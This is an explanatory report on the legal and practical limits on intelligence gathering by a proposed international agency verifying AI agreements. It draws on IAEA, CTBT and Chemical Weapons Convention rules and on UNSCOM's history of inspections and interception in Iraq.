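# Limits on intelligence work by an international AI verification agency

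## Why a verification agency needs intelligence, and why states fear it

A verification agency is an international body that checks whether states keep an agreement. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors work under a system called safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work on chemical weapons. Neither has much power to punish. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that both bodies inspect and report, and that governments and the UN Security Council then decide what to do.

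Researchers have since drafted plans for a similar agency for artificial intelligence. A treaty text published in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposes a Coalition Technical Body (CTB). Either agency would have to find things that governments may be hiding, and national intelligence services have the most practice at that. The states that set up such an agency therefore have to decide how much intelligence work it may do itself and how much intelligence it may get from national services.

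### What there is to check

Verification starts with each state declaring what it has and where. Inspectors then monitor the declared sites. The agency's remaining task is to search for undeclared sites, which are facilities that a state should have reported but did not.

At a declared site, inspectors know the location and have a right of entry that the host has accepted. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the IAEA's methods at such sites include remote surveillance, environmental sampling and accounting for nuclear material as it moves through a plant. If the building also holds unrelated secrets, the two sides can agree on managed access, which allows inspection under restrictions such as covering equipment or limiting routes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are hopeful about AI verification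 because they think physical inspection can often stand in for data-centre monitoring tools that do not exist yet. These methods do not require spying, but they work only at sites the inspectors have been told about.

To deal with hidden sites, the chemical weapons treaty lets a state request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another state, which the host cannot refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has ever used this procedure, called a challenge inspection. To use it, a state would first have to know which site to name.

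An agency verifying an AI agreement would have four kinds of thing to check: AI chips, data centres, training runs and research. It would want to know who holds the chips, which are the specialised processors on which developers train and run their models. Data centres house these chips, often by the thousand. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and an agreement might cap its size or require tests of the result. Research, the least tangible of the four, can produce better algorithms that let developers do more with the same chips, so a limit on chips alone would constrain developers less over time.

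A verification agency would need intelligence mostly to find what states have not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight published proposals by purpose. It places on-site inspectors, cameras and chip-level monitoring under controlling known facilities, and production tracking under controlling new chips. Satellites, signals interception, human sources and whistleblower protections are all under finding hidden capacity. Financial intelligence is the exception, grouped with the tracking of new chips.

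Public information can help the agency locate AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities holding 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it counted worldwide in 2025. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It could also name the owning company for 15.7 million of the chips, but that doesn't show where they are. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Chips also lack the radioactivity that helps border guards detect nuclear material. So the smaller the cluster that could break the agreement, the more the agency depends on people disclosing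 it. If states tracked every new chip from the factory onward, Koopmanschap and Barten observe, the agency would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

Research is even harder to monitor. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide, according to an estimate that Scher cites, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing the ideas at scale takes far more capacity, which investigators could look for. Even so, most of the ways Scher lists to find covert projects involve learning from people: whistleblowers, interviews, sting operations, and intelligence gathering on known and unknown targets. For organisations that have declared themselves, Scher lists auditors and code review. Perhaps tens of thousands of people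 would be worth watching, which is manageable. But Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, which would leave fewer employees who could be interviewed or become whistleblowers.

### Whose intelligence it is

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2006), in *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War*, uses "secret intelligence" for information that a state obtains without the consent of the state that controls it. Such intelligence comes mainly from human sources, intercepted communications and imagery (now mostly from satellites). Arms control treaties use a politer term, national technical means (NTM), for a state's own monitoring capabilities, such as satellites and signals interception, when used to check compliance. Reading public sources such as newspapers, company filings or scientific journals raises no legal problem.

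States own nearly all secret intelligence. Chesterman concludes that international organisations will have to rely on what their members give them. This usually takes the form of a member-state submission, which is information, often intelligence, that a government gives the agency about itself or another state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the IAEA has gained from such submissions in the cases of Iran and North Korea.

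The weakness of a submission is that the government handing it over chooses what to include and seldom explains how it knows. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among six layers of AI verification, alongside devices on or near the chips, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. States have long gathered intelligence and may be able to do so without anyone's cooperation, but Baker and colleagues rate it as more adversarial than the other layers and harder for third parties, such as an agency, to verify.

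### Five questions

Anyone who writes the rules for an agency has to answer five questions about intelligence.

1. May the agency engage in covert collection, that is, gather information secretly and without the consent of the state it concerns?
2. May it engage in covert tasking, that is, secretly direct a person, an inspector or an intelligence service to collect particular information?
3. May it accept member-state submissions?
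4. To whom may it pass them?
5. What evidence does it need before it acts?

An agency could refuse to run informants and still read every file that governments send it. Tasking, in which the agency asks a government to collect particular information, is harder to judge. If an analyst at the agency tells a friendly government that a satellite picture of a certain warehouse would be useful, that may be an ordinary request for help. But if the analyst asks in secret and the government responds by bribing a guard, the agency has come close to spying, even though it employs no spies.

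A state accused on the basis of shared intelligence has a fair claim to see the evidence, but the government that supplied it also has a fair claim to protect its source. The supplier will normally insist on originator control, also called the third-party rule, under which the recipient may pass shared intelligence on only with the supplier's consent. Intelligence services are wary even of friends. Chesterman describes their partnerships as concentric rings of trust, in which countries that cannot keep secrets are often placed in the same outer ring as countries that secrets must be kept from. A large agency with staff from many rival states would start with little of that trust.

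The standard way to check a doubtful report is to corroborate it with a source that does not depend on the first. Two governments that repeat the same defector's story count as one source. The agency might also need less evidence to put a question to a state than to accuse it in public. Chesterman warns that officials who have rarely seen intelligence tend to give too much weight to a document stamped "secret".

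### What the law says about spying

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another's territory unless some rule permits it. A state can give permission by consent, as when it agrees to a treaty that lets inspectors enter a laboratory. That consent does not allow an inspector to break into the office next door.

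A country's territory includes its airspace but not the outer space above it. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, the United States did not protest the shootdown or the pilot's trial. By contrast, Chesterman writes that no state has formally protested against surveillance satellites. Photographing a data centre from orbit is therefore much easier to defend legally than paying an informant inside it.

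A separate rule, non-intervention, forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide for itself. Spying alone usually does not break this rule. The Lieber Institute's *International Law and Intelligence Gathering* (2024) cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert study of international law on cyber operations, for the view that espionage alone is not coercive.

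The legality of peacetime espionage is unsettled. Customary international law depends on both what states do and what they believe the law to be, and these conflict on spying because most states practise it although most also denounce it. Some lawyers infer that international law does not regulate espionage, or even permits it. Others hold that sovereignty and human rights constrain it as they do other state conduct. Chesterman places intelligence in a "legal penumbra", at the edge of several bodies of law.

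*The Place of Espionage in International Law* (Müller and Siebenrock, 2026) divides spying into three categories. Some is unlawful. Some is actively supported by law, as in diplomacy and arms control, and other states must not obstruct it. Most falls in between, where a state may try to spy and its target may try to stop it. Chesterman had earlier argued similarly that when states agree in an arms control treaty to use their national technical means and not to interfere with each other's, they in effect create a right to collect intelligence. That right covers only compliance with the treaty and belongs only to the states that signed it.

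The disagreement is sharpest over hacking, which matters for AI because so much of the evidence would be on servers. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that copying data from a computer in another country does not violate that country's sovereignty if it causes no harm there. The African Union, on behalf of its 55 member states, rejected that view in 2024. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, sides with the African Union and compares hacking to unauthorised overflight, which is unlawful even when the aircraft damages nothing. Terry is arguing for a position, and several states, including Germany and the United States, have publicly backed some threshold of harm. But so many governments have publicly opposed a special exemption for cyber espionage that an agency could hardly assume one exists.

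### Why an agency is not in a state's position

The arguments that excuse espionage are about states. Asaf Lubin, for example, defends peacetime spying as a sovereign's prerogative, a liberty that each state has and that its rivals may resist. An international organisation is not a sovereign, and the International Court of Justice (1996) held that a "principle of speciality" governs such bodies. Unlike states, they have no general competence, only the powers that their members give them for a common purpose. The court applied this principle when it declined to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal. The organisation could deal with the health effects of such weapons, but their legality lay outside its functions.

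A state can claim to be free to spy if the law does not address espionage, but a verification agency whose founding treaty does not address it has to show where its power to spy comes from.

The same opinion accepts that organisations have implied powers, which their treaties do not spell out but which are essential to their duties. An agency with a duty to find hidden data centres might argue that it cannot do so without informants. But informants may not be essential, because members can submit their own intelligence and the treaty can provide for inspections. Founding states could remove the doubt by granting the power expressly. A state that agreed to covert collection on its territory would then have little ground to complain about it later, but this would not apply to states outside the agreement, which would not have consented.

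A verification agency and a state also face different risks when they spy. States treat one another's captured spies with some restraint because they expect the same in return, and a diplomat caught spying is usually just expelled. An agency has no spies to exchange and no foreign diplomats to expel, and its inspectors can work inside other countries only as long as their hosts allow it.

Host states have reasons to fear even honest inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on national technical means instead. Data centres hold both trade and military secrets. The agency's own files would also be a valuable target, since they would gather many states' sensitive information in one place.

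The agency will miss violations if it has too little information, or if it loses access because it appears to be spying. It can give that appearance without running any agents. UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, ended amid accusations that it had served American intelligence, and Chesterman worries that a body that passively receives intelligence can lose its legitimacy merely because one government is perceived to be steering it. Chesterman recommends that international criminal courts, which also borrow intelligence, draw on more varied suppliers and build up the staff to judge critically what they receive. A verification agency could do the same, provided that more than one government with good satellites is willing to share intelligence.

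## The first treaty rules on secrecy, spying and consent, 1957 to 1998

Plans for an AI agency borrow many of their rules on secrecy and inspection from a few arms control treaties. The oldest of these is the Statute of the IAEA, in force since 1957. The IAEA's job was to spread nuclear technology as well as monitor it, and this dual role helps explain the Statute's clauses on information.

### The nuclear agency's staff and its secrets

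Article VII.F forbids the Director General and staff to "seek or receive instructions" from anyone outside the IAEA, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Staff also may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. An inspector who photographs a loading dock because an intelligence service at home wanted the picture breaks the rule on instructions. An IAEA official who asks the same service for a picture probably does not, since the article covers instructions to staff but not requests from them.

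Under Article VIII of the IAEA Statute, each member "should" supply whatever information it judges would be helpful. The article's next paragraph uses the stronger "shall" for scientific results from projects the IAEA has assisted. Governments therefore decide for themselves what other information to send. The IAEA must then assemble what it receives and make it available "in an accessible form". This works for reactor physics, but a government that sent satellite pictures of a neighbour's secret plant would hardly want them made accessible. The Statute has no provision for information that comes with conditions.

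Inspectors have broad powers, but only for projects and arrangements where the IAEA applies safeguards. The IAEA designates them after consulting the state, and they have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need, as well as to people who work with the material. The state may send officials with them, provided the officials do not hold them up. Article III.D adds a general duty to observe "the sovereign rights of States".

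The detailed rules are in INFCIRC/153, a model agreement from the early 1970s (copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS). It was the template for the safeguards that states without nuclear weapons had to accept when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 5 obliges the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The IAEA may not publish what it learns through the agreement or pass it to any state, organisation or person. It may, however, give specific information to its Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees it, and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as the work requires. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) shows that a set of rules from 1965 already contained almost the same prohibition.

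Paragraph 5 was meant to protect the inspected state, which hands over its plans and accounts. The model agreement also lets that state keep its most sensitive design information on its own territory, where inspectors can read it but not take a copy. An AI agency could treat a developer's code the same way. A third government that supplies intelligence about the inspected state gets some protection from the general duty of confidentiality, but it has no right to decide who on the Board or the staff sees its material.

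The model agreement also lets states reject individual inspectors. The Director General sends the state each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also object at any time after accepting, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. A government that suspects an inspector of working for a rival's intelligence service can therefore have that person removed without proof. Because states can also use this right to stall inspections, the Director General may refer repeated refusals to the Board.

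Routine inspectors go only to agreed points in declared plants. To see more, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, as it did in North Korea in 1993. It may do so when it considers that information "made available by the State", including the results of routine inspections, is not adequate for its task. The clause does not mention information from other governments. The IAEA and the state then consult, and inspectors get the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state does not agree, the dispute can go to the IAEA's Board or to arbitration. Where action is "essential and urgent", the Board can call on the state to act without delay, but it cannot force the state to let inspectors in.

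### What the 1997 protocol added

Iraq had hidden a weapons programme while accepting safeguards on its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA published a model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can sign to give inspectors more information and wider access. According to the NPT Briefing Book, the protocol was in force in 144 states, plus the European nuclear body Euratom, at the end of 2025. Another 12 states, including Iran, had signed it but not brought it into force.

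The protocol lets inspectors go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours'. Outside such sites, the IAEA may specify "any location" for environmental sampling, in which inspectors test air, water, soil or dust for traces of nuclear work. If the state cannot provide access there, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the request at adjacent locations or by other means. The notice must be in writing and give reasons, so an IAEA team acting on a secret tip needs a reason it can write down without revealing the source.

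When the IAEA finds a question or an inconsistency, Article 4.d requires it to let the state explain. It normally does this before asking for access, though it can seek access first if delay would defeat the purpose. It may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. This modest rule of fairness is easier to follow if the IAEA can tell the state what the accusation is based on.

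Under one clause, states that export certain nuclear equipment tell the IAEA where it went, and the IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. If the two accounts differ, the IAEA has found a discrepancy without spying, by comparing declarations that both governments knowingly made. The same check would suit the chip-tracking proposals in Section 1.

Article 7 introduces managed access, which lets a state ask for restrictions that protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that could help others build nuclear weapons. The state may tell the IAEA in advance which places will need them. The restrictions cannot stop inspectors from doing what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The article leaves the IAEA and the state to work out how much access this requires at each place.

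The protocol also made it harder for states to block inspectors by not responding. Under Article 11, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months, whereas the older model agreement required the state's consent. Article 15 requires a "stringent regime" for confidential information, with rules on staff contracts and on what happens after a leak. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically.

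### The bargain over satellites

The IAEA's rules say little about national spying. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed it explicitly in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972) provides that each side would check the other's compliance with its own national technical means, used "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Neither side would interfere with the other's means when they operated lawfully, or use "deliberate concealment measures" to impede the checking. They did not have to change existing construction or assembly practices, so a factory that had always assembled radars under a roof could continue to do so.

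The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty never defines national technical means, so neither government had to list its satellites. It protects them only if they operate lawfully, which covers a camera in orbit but would not cover a spy plane over Soviet territory. The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could raise ambiguous activities and cases of unintended interference, and could share further information, but only voluntarily. No international agency took part. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a reference page from Atomic Archive, records that the United States withdrew in June 2002. By then, several other arms control treaties had similar clauses.

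The same bargain was harder to make among many states, because few had spy satellites. Negotiators of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) faced this problem. FAS's *Article IV*, a copy of an American analysis of the treaty's verification rules, recounts that some governments wanted to exclude national technical means altogether because they expected the states with the best equipment to use it in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted on including them, both for checking compliance and as grounds for an inspection.

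The compromise is in Article IV of the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023), the official text from the organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force. States may use information from national technical means if they obtain it consistently with international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States". The governments with reservations proposed those last words. The United States considers them redundant, because respect for sovereignty was already a principle of international law. Satellite photographs are allowed under either reading. The words would matter more for data that a government had copied from a foreign server, since states still disagree over whether such copying violates sovereignty.

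The CTBT keeps the ban on interference with lawful monitoring, so a state may not blind or jam another's satellites. But Article IV has no equivalent of the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment, and it confirms each state's right to protect sensitive installations unrelated to the treaty. From outside, a building hidden for legitimate military reasons can look much like one hidden to cheat. Data centres would often raise this problem, because many are windowless and guarded.

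The treaty also reduces the advantage of the satellite powers by giving every party access to all the data, raw and processed, from an International Monitoring System. This is a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The host states own and run the stations. The organisation's technical staff process and report the data but, according to the American analysis, have no authority to declare that a state has broken the treaty. Governments judge that for themselves. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board.

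### Thirty votes for an inspection

Any party to the CTBT can request an on-site inspection of another. The request must rest on data from the monitoring network, "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or both. An informant's report would not be enough by itself. According to FAS, the request must also include all the data behind it and the place and estimated time of the suspected explosion.

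The timetable is short because some traces of a nuclear explosion fade quickly. The Director-General passes the request to the suspected state within six hours and to all other parties within 24. The suspected state has up to 72 hours to explain itself. The 51-member Executive Council must vote within 96 hours of the request, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour. Inspectors arrive no later than the sixth day.

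Those 30 votes settled a long argument over what negotiators called red-light and green-light systems. In a red-light system, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. In a green-light system, the council must vote in favour, and some governments wanted to require a two-thirds majority. The CTBT uses a green-light system to start an inspection and a red-light system to continue it. The team reports within 25 days, and the inspection may continue unless a majority of the whole council votes against it.

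An inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members, a little under three-fifths, so abstentions and absences in effect count as votes against. Twenty-two members can block an inspection by declining to take sides. The treaty has never entered into force, so no one knows how such a vote would go.

The requesting state also gives up some secrecy, because it has to submit its data and every party then receives the request. A government with an excellent satellite may say nothing rather than reveal the satellite's capabilities to its rivals.

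### Challenge inspection, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW administers, adopted the red-light procedure for challenge inspections. A state with doubts about another should first try to settle them through consultation where possible, but this does not affect its right to request a challenge inspection, according to *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

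1. The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time. It names the site, explains its concern and supplies the information on which the concern rests.
2. The Director-General tells the suspected state which site the inspectors want to see. The copy of the rules kept by FAS requires this at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival in the country.
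3. The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected one takes part in the decision.
4. The inspectors arrive. They come from a list drawn up specially for this work, according to US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The host can propose a different boundary for the site and negotiate over it, while the team watches the exits. The host must give access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.
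5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it.
6. The council reviews the final report. It considers whether the host has broken the treaty and whether the requesting state has abused its right.

The council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, so an inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members decline to vote against it. This is far easier for an accuser than winning 30 supporting votes, as the CTBT requires.

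The host's main protection comes once the inspection team is at the gate. The host cannot refuse access altogether, but it can negotiate how much the inspectors see, taking account of any constitutional limits on searches. Under managed access, it can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. Inspectors may also have to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

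Some of these rules would work badly for AI. A chemical inspector can work around a computer that someone has switched off, but in a data centre the computers are what need inspecting. The host could also have five days before inspectors enter, given 12 hours' notice and 108 hours of possible delay. Chemical residues often last longer than that, and nobody could empty a large data centre unnoticed in that time, but the records of a training run are much easier to delete.

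The inspectors may learn secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. A Confidentiality Annex governs how the OPCW handles these secrets. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the annex binds states as fully as the main text. Staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. The Director-General investigates suspected leaks, and a special commission can consider disputes between states over them.

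No challenge inspection has yet taken place, despite serious accusations. In April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. The OPCW investigated through a fact-finding mission rather than a challenge inspection. More than two decades after the Convention took effect, Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory".

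A government considering the first request has several reasons to hesitate. It would have to reveal part of what it knows. The inspectors might find nothing, perhaps because the host had used its five days to hide evidence, and the host could then claim to have been cleared. The host might also retaliate with a request of its own. Some officials and outside analysts have warned that the power will lose its deterrent value if no one uses it. It may still have deterred a few states that did not want to be the first target, though there is no good way to measure that.

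### What the United States kept back

A treaty's inspection rights also depend on the laws each state passes to carry them out. The law the United States passed for the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998 lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility in the country after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. In such cases, the Convention allows the host to use managed access, but not to refuse a challenge inspection.

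The law also prohibits sending samples from inspections in the United States to laboratories abroad. The Convention provides for at least two OPCW-approved laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves a site, and under the American rule both would have to be in the United States. Even if both did honest work, a foreign government that doubted American compliance would have reason to want one of them elsewhere. The administration later published its proposed rules on sampling and inspection in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999).

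No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no President has had to decide whether to refuse one. But any other state could write the same exception into its own law, and inspectors could then enter sensitive sites only when the host agreed. An AI treaty would face the same risk, because the most capable data centres may well do military work.

### The five questions in these texts

None of these treaties authorises an agency to collect information covertly. Under the principle of speciality, an international organisation has only the powers its member states give it, so the lack of authorisation is close to a prohibition. Inspectors under these treaties give notice, accept escorts and keep to agreed activities.

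The texts bar governments from secretly directing inspectors, and the CTBTO text repeats the IAEA's ban on outside instructions almost word for word. They do not address whether an agency may secretly ask a government to collect information. The closest provision is a clause that lets the CTBT's technical staff coordinate one state's requests to another for more data, which is an open procedure.

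All three agencies may accept submissions from member states, but they differ much more in how they handle them. The IAEA must generally not share what it learns with other states, while under the CTBT an inspection request goes to every party. None of the three gives a supplier originator control. Even under the Confidentiality Annex, a state can insist on confidential treatment only for information about itself. If it submits a report on a neighbour, the Director-General decides how confidential the report is. A supplier can therefore protect its source only by leaving information out of its submission.

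The evidence an agency needs depends on what it plans to do. The IAEA's Board can report a state to the Security Council without proof that the state has diverted anything, if inspectors are "not able to verify" that it has not. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A challenge inspection requires even less evidence, and goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council dismisses the request as frivolous, abusive or out of scope. The treaties never require corroboration. Under the CTBT, a single satellite image could in principle support an inspection request, even if no other government had seen anything and the monitoring stations had recorded nothing.

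## Inspectors and spies in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

In April 1991, weeks after an American-led coalition had driven its army out of Kuwait, Iraq accepted the ceasefire terms set by the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and it had 15 days to declare what it held. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the declaration and oversee the destruction, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM could inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others it chose. Unlike inspectors under the later chemical weapons treaty, it did not have to wait for a state to accuse Iraq. Iraq could not export oil until the Council agreed that it had complied.

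Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, expected a quick technical job. Iraq was losing about $30 million a day in oil sales, and he assumed it would rather have the money than the weapons. In the Yale-UN Oral History interview *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he recalls that this idea lasted a month or two. At a chemical weapons plant, inspectors found that someone had just burned documents outside the laboratories. In June, guards kept a nuclear team out of a site identified in satellite pictures. When inspectors chased a convoy of trucks leaving by the back, Iraqi personnel opened fire. Ekéus had recruited experts to check a list of weapons, but they now had to find weapons missing from it.

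### What governments lent

The Security Council kept UNSCOM out of the ordinary UN budget so that the General Assembly could not interfere. Voluntary contributions and frozen Iraqi assets paid for it at first. Ekéus thought this protected UNSCOM's independence, but it also left it relying on whatever governments would give. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000), which contains the plan for UNSCOM's successor, national governments supplied and paid most of UNSCOM's staff.

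One of them was Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marine Corps. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998), an interview recorded two months after he resigned from UNSCOM, he says the important posts went mainly to Americans and Britons because their governments had the best experts and were willing to lend them. UNSCOM first hired him in 1991 to set up a small unit in New York to receive and analyse the information governments sent. From July 1995 the US Department of Defense paid his salary while he worked on finding what Iraq was hiding.

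Much of the early material consisted of photographs from an American U-2 plane. UNSCOM chose the targets and passed them to the State Department. The United States flew the plane at its own expense, and its analysts examined the film before giving UNSCOM prints and a report. UNSCOM was thus directing a state's intelligence work, but it did so openly. It told Iraq in advance when and where the plane would enter on each flight, though not what it would photograph. The pilot was formally under UN command. Ekéus thought this important because Iraq might otherwise have hanged him as a spy if it had shot him down.

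Other help gave the suppliers more control. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office in Bahrain called Gateway, where they briefed inspection teams on the way into Iraq and questioned them on the way out. The answers went to the four governments, whose analysts sent their conclusions back to UNSCOM. At first the United States showed its satellite pictures only to American inspectors. Ritter says UNSCOM staff threatened to shut Gateway down over this, and that UNSCOM later decided for itself who needed to see the pictures and often included Russians and French.

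Rules on sharing intelligence could also keep material from UNSCOM even when the country that supplied it wanted UNSCOM to have it. Ritter says that Israel gave the United States reports on Iraqi weapons, hoping they would reach the inspectors. American rules allowed Washington to pass on another country's intelligence only if it could confirm the reports from its own sources. It often could not, and the reports piled up. Israel eventually approached UNSCOM directly, and in 1995 UNSCOM began taking U-2 film to Israel for analysis. Ekéus agreed to the partnership reluctantly. According to Ritter, Ekéus feared that UNSCOM would be finished if anyone found out.

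Inspectors on loan signed agreements to report only to UNSCOM. A government that wanted information had to ask Ekéus, who might release an inspection report after removing sensitive details such as the names of companies that had sold equipment to Iraq. Ekéus believes that most inspectors kept their word. Ritter told the Yale-UN Oral History that every inspector on loan still briefed the government that had sent them. He also accuses Russia of questioning its inspectors while they were still in Iraq and passing the results to Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister. Ritter gives no proof, and he had fallen out with several governments by then. But *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reports that a senior American official conceded part of his claim in January 1999, telling reporters that Americans on loan worked only for UNSCOM but that Washington debriefed them afterwards.

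### The interception UNSCOM approved

By the mid-1990s UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq's presidential security services were hiding the weapons. The same services guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. A recording that helped inspectors understand how Iraq hid a missile could also help a foreign government that wanted to remove Saddam. Ekéus said he warned members of the Security Council about this overlap in early 1997.

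He had approved the interception a year earlier. According to a *Washington Post* article of January 1999, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, Ritter proposed the idea in 1995, and during 1996 and 1997 inspectors took commercial radio scanners into Iraq and recorded the security services' communications. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. At this stage UNSCOM's chairman authorised the missions and its inspectors carried them out, so this was covert collection by an international agency.

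In March 1998 the United States took control and replaced the portable scanners with automated equipment that sent the recordings to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. American officials said the change protected inspectors, who would have been in danger if Iraq had caught them carrying the scanners. Ritter accused Washington of pushing Britain and Israel out so that it alone would have the results.

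The NSA now decided what to record and what to pass on. It gave UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, only the parts it considered relevant. No one else at UNSCOM could see them, including Ritter, who resigned that August. Israel had provided complete transcripts, but the NSA returned only partial ones, and UNSCOM had no way to tell what was missing. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans eventually let them visit NSA headquarters to look at the raw material.

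UNSCOM had struggled to get results even while its own inspectors were making the recordings. In September 1996, Ekéus complained in a memo to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had been denied the data from three such missions (Gellman 1999, *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*).

UNSCOM's right to intercept communications is debatable. Resolution 687 provides for on-site inspection and does not mention interception. Ekéus argued that UNSCOM was entitled to use sensors, and that listening was a fair response to Iraq's constant spying on the inspectors. The monitoring plans that the Council approved later in 1991 gave him some support, because they included a right to use any relevant technology (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels*). But an adviser to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told Gellman that UNSCOM had broken its mandate by helping to build an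 intelligence system for the United States. The adviser said the UN could not take part in overthrowing one of its own members.

The interception brought UNSCOM modest benefits. The recordings included warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming, but decoding took too long for the inspectors to use them. The recordings were more helpful for learning how Iraq organised the concealment. American officials said the material they kept had been of little value against the Iraqi government. UNSCOM seems to have gained more from a defection. When Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq had to admit that it had been hiding material. It then led Ekéus to a chicken farm and handed over about 1.5 million pages of documents, which Ritter thought were more informative than Kamel.

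### The interception UNSCOM was not told about

In March 1999 Gellman described a second operation, citing documents and unnamed American officials. UNSCOM used cameras to watch more than 300 Iraqi sites, and technicians lent by the United States had installed the radio links that carried the pictures to Baghdad. Gellman's sources said the technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden interception equipment in the links. The equipment picked up ordinary military communications, which were useful to American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. An UNSCOM inspector said the commission had no interest in how Iraq rotated its troops.

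If the account is accurate, this was a clear case of covert tasking, because American intelligence services secretly directed people who were supposed to be working for UNSCOM, and the intelligence went only to the United States. Officials told Gellman they wanted access to Iraqi communications that did not depend on a multinational body. They had considered the damage that exposure would do to arms control, but thought discovery unlikely. They did not tell Ekéus or Butler about the operation. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA did tell Duelfer, so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

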